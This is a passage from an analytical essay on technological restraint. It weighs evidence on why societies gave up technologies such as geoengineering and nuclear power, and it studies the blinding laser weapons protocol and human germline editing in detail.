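Many entries may have failed for ordinary technical or economic reasons. Maas writes that electric cars, which had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But touring required range, and batteries were poor. He acknowledges that in some of his cases people gave up because they thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Even well-documented projects are hard to classify. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur, an American plan for X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, to concerns about risk and treaty commitments. *Incentivized technologies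 not pursued*, a similar collection by the research group AI Impacts, lists it among uninvestigated cases, outside its main category of restraint.

AI Impacts uses a narrower criterion than Maas. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. In principle, this excludes technologies that nobody wanted. But the researchers have to decide why an actor held back before they can include a case, and that is usually the point in dispute. They also want to learn under what circumstances such concerns can overcome large incentives. That requires cases where actors went ahead despite the concerns, which a list of successes leaves out.

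The project has investigated three technologies in detail. The estimates of value are its own.

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
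| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but receive little credit for benefits |

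Geoengineering has the largest apparent incentive, since AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at only about a thousandth of its benefit. There is good evidence that a taboo held back research. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of geoengineering papers had risen more than twentyfold. The fact that nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale is much weaker evidence of restraint. Warming has not yet done very much damage, and geoengineering would cool the planet within months or years, so governments have had little reason to start early.

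Italy banned nuclear power while neighbouring France built many plants, so the technology was clearly workable. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules raised the cost of building a plant in the United States by a factor of ten, which complicates the objection that some technologies simply cost too much. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, as new technologies usually do. Opposition and regulation then slowed construction, which left companies fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. When a technology failed because of its cost, it matters whether it was already too expensive before the restraint began.

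The case of challenge trials is mixed. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, so the method was known and permitted. The first one for a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in other ways. Faster approval might have saved many lives, but it is unclear how much extra money Pfizer or Moderna would have made. AI Impacts sees this uncertainty about profit as the biggest reason to doubt all three cases. A technology can be worth trillions to humanity but very little to anyone able to develop it, so that nobody is strongly tempted to do so.

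The project's list of uninvestigated cases has similar problems. It includes airships, which faster aeroplanes replaced, and chlorofluorocarbons. Downs and colleagues use the chlorofluorocarbon treaty as an example of one that required little more than producers were already willing to do.

A fairer list would start from predictions instead of outcomes. It could include every technology that experts in 1960 considered feasible and valuable, and record which arrived, which proved unworkable and which people held back. The forecasters would have misjudged some of them, as they did with cloning, but the successes and failures of restraint would have had the same chance of being included.

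### Does restraint only postpone?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, even the genuine cases on these lists are temporary, because a ban can only delay such capabilities.

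There is a strong case for this conjecture. To prevent a technology forever, restraint has to hold everywhere and in every year. Even a ban with only a 1% chance of failing each year has just a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. Progress in neighbouring fields also usually makes the banned technology cheaper, so more people can develop it. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so a technology that people abandoned for a better substitute does not count against it. Many of Maas's own examples also fit. England eventually got mechanised sawmills, Japan readopted guns, and electric cars returned. Neural networks now dominate AI, though he suggests that an early focus on other methods may have delayed them by decades.

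The argument from accumulating risk assumes, however, that the yearly chance of failure stays above some minimum. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the restraint has almost an even chance of lasting forever. The chance could fall like this if people lose the relevant skills, monitoring improves or interest fades. It could also rise as the technique gets easier. So the conjecture depends partly on whether old restraints fail less often than young ones.

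No amount of waiting can refute the conjecture, because its defenders can always answer "not yet". They can also say that a missing capability was never important or never possible. Teller's giant bomb, for example, has gone unbuilt for decades, but few people can think of a use for it.

Evidence could still make the conjecture less likely. The best evidence would be a capability that had been shown to be feasible, was getting cheaper, had no substitute and was clearly wanted by some people, but that nobody obtained for many decades while attempts became rarer. To avoid arguments afterwards, defenders would have to specify in advance which capabilities are important and roughly how long they should take to arrive. For example, they might predict that somebody will have a capability within 50 years of a mid-sized company being able to afford it. Several exceptions would then count heavily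 against that version. The lack of a cloned child would not be an exception yet, because even Dolly was born only 30 years ago and demand for human clones is doubtful.

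## Evidence from inside the decision: blinding laser weapons

A government's contracts, orders and letters can sometimes show why it gave up a particular weapon, which statistics cannot do. Process tracing means testing a causal claim within a single case by looking for the documents and decisions that each rival explanation predicts. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons suits this method well because the US Army ordered a laser that could blind people, the Pentagon cancelled it five weeks later, and some of those involved put their reasons in writing.

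### Tests that evidence can pass or fail

Political scientists sort evidence by how likely we would be to find it if a hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. The percentages below are invented. The likelihood ratio here compares the hypothesis with its negation.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if true | If false | Ratio if we find it | Ratio if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
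| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. If a campaign against laser weapons led the Pentagon to cancel a laser weapon, the cancellation order must have come after the campaign began. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because many unrelated orders also came after the campaign began.

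Smoking-gun evidence would be surprising unless the hypothesis were true, such as a general's letter protesting that civilians have taken away a weapon he wanted. Most true hypotheses lack such evidence, so failing to find it counts only slightly against them. Doubly decisive evidence, which is rare, strongly supports a hypothesis if found and counts strongly against it if absent. Straw-in-the-wind evidence barely changes the odds.

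A campaign and a weapon's low military value can also both explain why the weapon was banned. The campaign may have succeeded because the weapon had little value, so evidence of low value counts against the campaign's influence only if low value would have led to the same outcome without the campaign.

### What the protocol forbids

The ban on using or transferring blinding lasers covers any laser "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if it has other combat functions. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. States must also take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers.

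*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations, which Doswald-Beck attended for the Red Cross. The American delegates said that the word "specifically" covered a weapon with blinding as one of its functions, but the French took it to mean "exclusively". The Red Cross persuaded delegates to spell out the American reading. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

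Armies are therefore still allowed to build the forbidden weapon, and to use other lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable sensors, dazzle people temporarily or kill them. The exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment is especially awkward because binoculars concentrate the beam into the user's eyes without being damaged themselves. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption can't cover such blindness because it is deliberate, but this isn't explicit in the treaty's text.

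The definition of blindness also fits laser injuries poorly. An eye specialist told delegates that the standard chart test measures blur, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a numerical definition, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

### The American and Chinese lasers

American companies began developing laser weapons for the Army in the mid-1970s. Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes in a report that May. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, a 42-pound device that a soldier attached to an M-16 rifle. It searched for enemy optics with one beam and disrupted them with another. The second beam could burn out a person's retinas from 3,000 feet. The Army wanted about 2,500 of the devices.

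The campaign for a ban started slowly. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. In 1988 American military lawyers concluded that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. Their memorandum, which the ICRC has reproduced, cited the failure of Sweden's latest proposals as a sign that other countries did not want a ban. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and spent several years lobbying governments. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol.

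*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck and Peters, 1996) cites documents for most of what happened next. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) adds the episode in Somalia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1995 | The United States is the only country to oppose a protocol at the last preparatory meeting |
| Early 1995 | American forces take experimental lasers to Somalia, but their commander forbids using them to dazzle people |
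| Spring | The Chinese company Norinco offers the ZM-87 laser for sale at an arms fair |
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes its report |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress ask Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit blinding |
| 31 August | The Army signs a production contract for the Laser Countermeasure System |
| 1 September | Perry prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and supports negotiations |
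| 5 October | Negotiators settle the text in Vienna, and Perry's deputy, John White, orders the Army to end the programme |
| 13 October | The conference adopts the protocol |

Accounts of the contract differ. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a second report that September, describes a $16.8 million contract for 50 working weapons and 25 training units, while Associated Press reports describe a $12 million contract for 20 weapons.

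American officials always described their laser as a weapon against optics, but Norinco's sales leaflet for the ZM-87 said openly that one major use was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy combatant. The company claimed that the laser could injure naked eyes two to three kilometres away. It weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod.

### Did the norm and the treaty stop it?

If moral objections stopped the American laser, there should be an order that came after the campaign and cited the new policy. Ideally, there should also be signs that the Army still wanted the weapon.

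Most of this evidence exists. The order came five weeks after Perry's statement, and the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, linked the two when he announced it. The strongest evidence is a letter described in the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). In it, General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, agreed to drop the laser but insisted that it was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war. The Army had said in September that Perry's policy did not affect it. If the Army had been looking for an excuse to abandon a bad weapon, it would have had little reason to write this.

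A rough calculation shows how much evidence the timing adds. The military had cancelled at least five of twelve programmes (the ten in the May report and two earlier ones) between 1983 and 1992. If each programme lasted eight years, which is a guess, that is about 5% a year, or 0.5% in any five weeks. If the new policy gave a 30% chance of cancellation in that period, the likelihood ratio is about 60 in favour of the policy. But the Pentagon was reviewing its laser programmes that summer, and reviews tend to find weak programmes. If the review alone raised the chance of cancellation to 5%, the ratio drops to 6. Doswald-Beck says that the Human Rights Watch report and Red Cross lobbying prompted the review. If so, the campaign deserves some credit whether the policy or the review led to the cancellation.

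The treaty cannot have caused the cancellation as binding law, since White cancelled the laser eight days before the treaty was adopted and nearly three years before it came into force. Perry also influenced the treaty, whose central article borrowed his wording. The treaty's optics exemption would arguably have allowed the laser, so the norm's best-documented effect was the cancellation of a weapon that the treaty may not forbid.

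The protocol's text did matter later, when an Army lawyer argued in November 1995 that it prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Peters reports that Perry rejected this reading in a letter to a member of Congress in May 1996.

The norm served military as well as humanitarian interests. Bacon also said the Vienna talks offered a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. American troops relied heavily on binoculars and sights, and the ZM-87 showed that other armies could soon have lasers to use against them. Doswald-Beck thinks the ZM-87's appearance helped the campaign by convincing indifferent governments that the threat was real.

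The evidence about China is much weaker. Doswald-Beck reports indications by mid-1996 that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market, but she cites no Chinese document that explains why. China welcomed the protocol in Vienna, so the norm may have led to the withdrawal, but poor sales could also explain it.

### Did armies see little value in it?

If blinding lasers are absent because they had little military value, we should find poor test results, indifferent officers, and projects cancelled before the campaign against the weapons had much support.

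There were many reasons besides a ban to abandon blinding lasers. C-CLAW, an early laser for tanks and helicopters, ended in 1983. According to NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled*, a spokesman said it had apparently lost out when the Army ranked its research projects. By some estimates, the United States had spent over $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. Field tests of the Laser Countermeasure System in 1994 brought complaints about its weight. Jan Lodal, a senior defence official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding, and Defence Secretary William Perry reportedly found little support for it among senior officers.

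There were practical reasons for doubt. A soldier with a rifle can usually see whether a shot has hit, but someone firing a laser often can't. Long-range guided weapons could already destroy most targets that a laser would only disable. As late as July 1995, the Army had not worked out tactics for using its lasers.

Other documents suggest there was real demand for the weapon. The Marine Corps had a formal requirement for a laser weapon and ranked it 14th of 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. The Army knew about the weight problem for a year before it signed the contract, and no new test between 31 August and 5 October seems to have changed its mind. The weapon's low value doesn't explain the timing well, but it helps explain why Perry could overrule the Army so easily, since few senior officers would fight for it.

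The withdrawal of the Dazer, a rival portable laser, fits the low-value explanation somewhat better. The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995) reports that Special Operations Command withdrew it before Perry's announcement. A spokesman said that the withdrawal was not a direct result of the new policy but did not know the reason. Officials may have anticipated the policy, or they may have had little use for a weapon of which only two existed.

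### Did permitted lasers replace it?

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm someone's vision temporarily. If armies gave up blinding lasers because dazzlers were good enough, we would expect to find planning documents from before the decision that named dazzlers as the alternative, followed by a transfer of money from blinding lasers to dazzlers.

The early documents support the opposite conclusion. In March 1995 the Pentagon told Congress that its programme for temporarily impairing vision had no funding. The commander in Somalia had just refused to use lasers for this purpose, and Britain had discontinued the dazzler it once put on warships. Many experts also doubted that a laser could dazzle safely, because a beam that merely dazzles at long range can permanently blind at close range.

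Later evidence suggests that militaries turned to substitutes. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned of an "explosion" of dazzler programmes and feared that some were blinding weapons in disguise. *Optical warfare*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that some money for the cancelled laser went to a device that kept only its ability to find enemy optics. This was still useful because soldiers could then attack the target by other means.

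Substitution thus looks more like a consequence of the ban than a reason for it. It may still explain why the ban has lasted, because a general who can dazzle an enemy has less reason to ask for a laser that blinds. If the ban pushed armies towards dazzlers, its benefit is however much less harm they do than blinding lasers would have done. The number of programmes alone isn't enough to calculate this, because a dazzler fired too close may still blind someone.

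### Is the ban a good precedent?

In 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Crootof (2015) disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own historical study with a similar one by Sean Watts, another legal scholar, to identify twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. A ban has better prospects if, for example, the weapon is ineffective, armies do not yet depend on it, other weapons can do the same job, and the rule is clear and narrow.

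Crootof argues that blinding lasers had many of these features. States knew what they were giving up, and could keep their range-finders and dazzlers. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, were already in use and could do things that no substitute could, such as react faster than a person. The only feature favouring a ban on them was public campaigning. Her objection resembles the earlier point about shallow treaties, which require little that states would not have done anyway.

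Armies had working prototypes, a signed contract and a laser on sale, so there was real demand for blinding lasers. But Crootof claims that they were not *uniquely* effective, and an order for 50 experimental weapons does little to refute that. The larger programme, worth about $275 million, still had to pass another review in early 1997. Without Perry's policy, the Army would probably have received the first batch. Given how many earlier lasers had failed, its chances of getting all 2,500 were perhaps no better than even.

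The lasers also match Crootof's list less closely than she suggests. She counts a clear rule as an advantage, but governments disagreed about what "specifically" meant, and within three weeks an Army lawyer had found a way to interpret the protocol as excluding individual soldiers. She also says that bans work better when others can identify violations, but the laser protocol has no inspections, and investigators often can't tell what kind of laser hurt someone.

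The case is therefore evidence that a campaign can stop a weapon that some officers want and the first units are about to receive, at least when its military value is modest. It is a poor guide to what would happen if armies thought the weapon might decide a war.

### Reported uses and injuries

Crootof wrote that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict, but some reports of suspected laser injuries predate the ban. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, possibly through deliberate misuse of range-finders. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the vision in his left eye, where doctors found damage consistent with laser burns. This is good evidence of a laser injury but not of a purpose-built weapon, and a second American with similar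 burns had been among friendly forces.

The reports since 1995 mostly describe milder effects:

- **Bosnia, 1998.** A laser injured two members of an American helicopter crew. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) gave no definite source, and in a second briefing the Department of Defense called the injuries minor and said that toy lasers seemed an unlikely cause. The injuries are well supported, but nobody established who was responsible or whether the act was hostile.
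- **Djibouti, 2018.** The United States said that lasers from near a Chinese base had caused minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it. The formal diplomatic complaint suggests that American officials were confident, but they published little of their evidence.
- **South China Sea, 2023.** The Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of a Philippine crew with a military-grade laser. It released images of the green beam, and China admitted using a laser, though only a hand-held one for measuring. The use of a laser is therefore well established, but its type and purpose are disputed.
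- **The Red Sea and waters near Britain, 2025.** Germany accused a Chinese warship in July of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft, which China denied. In November Britain said that a Russian ship had directed lasers at its pilots. Both accusations came from named governments, but neither included a permanent eye injury or public evidence about the laser's design.

None of these reports proves a breach of the protocol, which covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. But they show that states or their sailors are willing to point lasers at people, so the norm against blinding has not extended to targeting eyes in general.

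The lack of confirmed breaches is stronger evidence against large-scale use than against occasional use. If an army blinded hundreds of soldiers, doctors could recognise the retinal burns, so d, the chance of detection, would be high. A few uses in a remote war could easily go unnoticed or be mistaken for accidents with range-finders.

### Closed archives and flattering reasons

Almost all of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, partly because campaigners obtained Army documents under its freedom of information law. Even there, the record doesn't explain the most important decision. White's letter ending the programme cited only "a variety of reasons". Notes of his conversations with Perry might show whether they were worried about blinded soldiers, Congress, the Chinese laser or the weight of the backpack.

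Officials also choose which reasons to give. When Bacon announced the cancellation, he presented it as American leadership against blinding. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that he also said the weapon had little real value and was too heavy to carry with anything else. The humanitarian reason made the Pentagon look principled, while the practical one reassured people that it had given up nothing important. Both reasons could be true, but Bacon had a motive to give each one even if it wasn't.

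People on the losing side of a decision may have their own motives for explaining it as they do. John Gresham, an Army project manager, blamed the laser's end on anti-laser groups and public stigma. His account supports the view that the campaign worked, but it is also more comfortable for the Army than admitting that the product was bad. France's support for the ban raises similar doubts. Laser Focus World's *French seek blinding-laser-weapons ban* (1995) notes that it came amid international anger over French nuclear tests, when France would have welcomed credit for disarmament.

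Evidence is more convincing when its author did not know the outcome or had nothing to gain by giving it. The contract of 31 August is better evidence of demand than anything officials said afterwards, because the Army was committing money. Griffith's letter is also good evidence, though the general may have exaggerated his objections to protect his service's reputation if he expected others to read it.

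There is hardly any inside evidence from China. Its government rarely opens military records, so the lack of a known order withdrawing the ZM-87 is almost no evidence that none existed. Such an order could change the assessment of how far the treaty's influence extended. If it cited the Vienna talks, the norm would have stopped a weapon that its maker openly advertised for injuring eyes, whereas if it cited a lack of buyers, the strongest evidence for the norm would come from a single American programme.

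## What a breach and a permitted neighbour reveal: germline editing

Nobody has confirmed a cloned child or a breach of the laser protocol, but at least three children have grown from gene-edited embryos. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first two in November 2018, and the public knows of no births from anyone else's edited embryos, as Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* notes. Some countries permit mitochondrial replacement, a close relative of germline editing, and others block it, so we can see how often people use a similar technique when it is legal.

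### Why edited embryos are still unreliable

Heritable editing begins with IVF. An embryologist injects an editing tool into an egg, either with the sperm or some hours after fertilisation. If the tool changes a gene before the cell first divides, every cell of the child should carry the change. In the best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, a short piece of RNA (the guide) leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands there. The cell then repairs the cut, ideally with the sequence the scientists want.

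Early human embryos repair such cuts badly. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues tested CRISPR-Cas9 on embryos at Columbia University in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026). When they tried to copy the targeted stretches of DNA from 24 cells, 17 of 48 attempts produced nothing, possibly because the cell had lost that part of the chromosome. They also tried base editing, a newer method that nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter. In 77 cells from 13 embryos, it changed both copies of a cholesterol gene in 61%, one copy in 23% and neither in 16%.

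An embryo whose cells differ in this way is a mosaic. Most of the embryos had already duplicated their DNA when the team injected them, so the editor had four copies of the gene to change instead of two. Seven of the nine embryos the team checked cell by cell were mosaics. A clinic can't screen for this reliably, because it can safely remove only a few cells before transfer, usually from the layer that becomes the placenta. Those cells may have the right edit while the cells that become the child do not.

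How common off-target changes (edits in the wrong place) are depends heavily on the guide. One guide, aimed at genes for fetal haemoglobin, also caused edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and the worst of these was edited almost as often as the target. With the guide for the cholesterol gene, the team checked 146 sites and found edits at one, at a rate below 1%.

The June preprint reported no large deletions after base editing, in 124 samples for one of the genes. By the rule of three, zero in 124 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, or higher if errors tend to cluster within embryos. In September, when *Nature* published the final paper, Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reported that large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR. Dieter Egli, who led the study, said it was not currently possible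 to edit embryos safely for patients.

### The rules before November 2018

China's health ministry had prohibited editing embryos for reproduction in 2003, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, but no Chinese criminal law dealt specifically with it. In the United States, a clinic would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since late 2015, Congress has barred the agency from considering proposals involving gene-edited embryos through a clause in each year's spending bill, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. The older ban on federal funding for embryo research also applied.

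Scientists had their own norm. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. The norm had loosened slightly by 2017, when a committee of the American national academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria and did not call for an international ban.

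### What He Jiankui did, and who knew

He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes a meeting in Shenzhen in June 2017 where two of the couples agreed to take part. The edit had little medical purpose, since the clinic could remove the virus by washing the sperm. Two women became pregnant. One gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and a third child was born later.

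The experiment was less secret than it first seemed. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected. Several disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned that the experiment was risking the child's health and, when he heard of the pregnancy, asked in effect not to be kept informed. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, says he discouraged the plan, but he also congratulated He Jiankui on the pregnancy. Another associate offered to introduce He Jiankui to investors. None of them made the experiment public.

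He Jiankui had planned to announce the births a month or two after a second summit, in Hong Kong. But he had posted descriptions of the project in a Chinese clinical trial registry, where a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found them just before the summit opened. Within days, the Chinese government ordered the work to stop, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lesser sentences, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

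### What one breach proves

Since 2018, the births have ruled out the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, which is that other countries have no edited babies because making one is impossible. But perhaps nobody can make one well. He Jiankui's unpublished manuscript contains evidence of editing "gone awry", according to MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019). The target event has happened if it is any birth from an edited embryo, but probably not if it is the birth of a healthy child with the planned edit in every cell and no other edits.

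The breach also shows some demand for embryo editing, though probably less among patients than the eight couples suggest. At least two of the couples were having trouble conceiving and He Jiankui was offering them IVF, so they may have cared much more about having a baby than about having it edited. There is better evidence of demand among people who would sell the service. The court found that he had seen commercial benefits in embryo editing and began work on it in 2016, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). In 2017 he asked a business contact to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, and several wanted to hear more. The Scientist later reported that fertility clinics had asked him for advice.

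A breach also sets a lower bound on the rate of violations, which no number of quiet years can do. Scientists first reported editing human embryos in April 2015, about 11.6 years ago. With one known programme of transfers in that time, and assuming a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 460 years to one every two years. That range is very wide, but it excludes zero. The rate without any restraint should be at least as high, unless the taboo attracted people who wanted fame for breaking it. That may well have been part of He Jiankui's motive, since the court said that he and his colleagues sought "personal fame and gain".

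It is harder to say whether the norm restrained anyone else. Some of the best evidence that it did is He Jiankui's deception. South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports the court's finding that his team had forged an ethics certificate and that doctors implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited. People rarely forge an approval they expect to get honestly, so He probably thought that ethics committees and doctors would refuse, in which case the norm was restraining them. But the Chinese authorities had an interest in portraying him as a lone deceiver, and Cohen notes that they released no proof when they first accused him of forgery, though he later pleaded guilty.

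The 60 people He Jiankui confided in showed a weaker kind of restraint. Many thought the experiment was wrong but did no more than advise him against it. A norm against doing something is much less effective when people don't also feel obliged to report violations.

### Eight years without a known repeat

The public reaction and the prison sentence may have deterred others. Nobody has announced another edited baby in the eight years since, but how strongly this suggests deterrence depends on how likely another announcement would have been without them.

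The first announced births came 3.6 years after the first edited human embryos. The eight years since then, with no announced repeat, are about 2.2 times as long. If breaches arrive at random at a constant unknown rate and the reaction to the births deterred nobody, the chance of a second wait at least that long is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.2), or 31%. If the reaction made a repeat very unlikely, the chance of eight years without one would be about 95%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3, which would raise the probability of deterrence from 50% to about 75%.

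That is some evidence for deterrence, and perhaps it should count for a little more, because editing has become easier since 2018 and the rate should have risen. But He Jiankui went to prison after publicising his work, which gives the next person good reason to keep quiet, and a healthy edited child would be hard to detect. The punishment that deters breaches therefore also makes a lack of reports weaker evidence that none have occurred. China also made it a specific crime in 2021 to implant an edited or cloned embryo, and Japan passed its own ban in 2026, so we can't separate the effect of He's punishment from that of later laws.

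### A Russian plan that stopped

The case of Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, is a more direct test. In June 2019, seven months after the scandal, he said he wanted to transfer edited embryos to women, possibly before the end of the year. He first proposed editing CCR5, as He Jiankui had done, and then turned to a gene that causes deafness. He said five deaf couples were interested. Both partners in each couple had two faulty copies of the gene, so all their children would be deaf.

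Rebrikov had a laboratory, access to a clinic and possible patients, which is more than any would-be human cloner had. He also said he would ask for permission first. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry said clinical use of germline editing would be premature, and he is not known to have transferred an edited embryo.

The Russian scientist announced his plan when international condemnation was at its height, so it clearly didn't stop him from wanting to go ahead, but he lacked permission afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that a government can stop a capable scientist who disagrees with the norm, at least if that scientist is willing to obey. It is not conclusive, because the couples might have changed their minds or the edits might have failed in tests, and no internal Russian documents that could settle the matter are public. Someone who promises to wait for approval is also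 the easiest kind of person to stop with a rule. He Jiankui made no such promise and did not follow such a rule.

### Does embryo selection leave anything to edit?

Critics of germline editing often argue that hardly anyone needs it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF, test the embryos and transfer one without the disease. This fails only when every embryo will be affected, for example when each parent has two faulty copies of the gene for the same recessive disease.

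Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. A 2020 report by the American academies and the Royal Society estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease. If these couples were the only possible customers, their rarity would largely explain the absence of edited babies in rich countries.

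He Jiankui's patients had alternatives to editing. Their children were not at risk of inheriting a disease, and he chose the edit himself. The number of patients with no alternative is therefore a poor guide to the number of attempts, which can also depend on how many scientists want to be first. Demand could also come from wider groups. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, thinks editing might eventually help older women who get only a few embryos from each round of IVF. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that treating disease this way had no real benefit and that germline modification was "only for enhancement". He said almost everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby.

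Gene editing probably couldn't make a child more intelligent, because intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing, but people could still pay for it. The public also views gene editing much more favourably than cloning. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, although in most of those countries majorities also thought that research on gene editing was a misuse of technology.

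### The permitted neighbour

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal diseases. Mitochondrial replacement, also called three-person IVF, gives the child healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. British doctors fertilise the mother's egg and the donor's, then move the parents' chromosomes into the donor's. A daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable, although no one edits a gene.

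Like germline editing, the technique needs an IVF clinic and a very skilled embryologist, and it alters future generations. It has also attracted some of the same objections. The American budget clause blocks both. Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is still illegal there.

| Place | Rule on mitochondrial replacement | Known births |
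|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Legal since 2015, with approval for each patient | Eight reported by July 2025 |
| United States | Blocked by the budget clause since late 2015 | None |
| Mexico | No specific law | One, after treatment by a New York doctor in 2015 and a birth in 2016 |
| Ukraine | No specific law | Several, starting in January 2017 |
| Greece | Permitted as a trial | Six reported by 2023 |

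We can use the British figures to estimate roughly how many births the American clause prevented. The United States has about five times as many people, so at the British rate it would have had about 40 births over the same period. Even at a tenth of that rate, we would expect four, and the chance of none would be about 2%. That gives a likelihood ratio close to 50 in favour of the clause having stopped births in American clinics, compared with 1.35 in the middle estimate for human cloning.

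American history before the clause supports this. In the late 1990s a New Jersey clinic injected material from donor eggs, including mitochondria, into the eggs of women who had repeatedly failed to conceive, and more than a dozen children were born. The FDA told clinics in 2001 that they would need its permission, and the practice stopped. Because doctors were already using the technique when the FDA stepped in, this case provides before-and-after evidence that is missing for cloning.

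The comparison counts only births in American clinics, so it misses births abroad that involved American patients or doctors. For the 2016 birth, the New York doctor John Zhang made the embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, for a couple from Jordan. Some of the missing 40 births may have happened in other countries.

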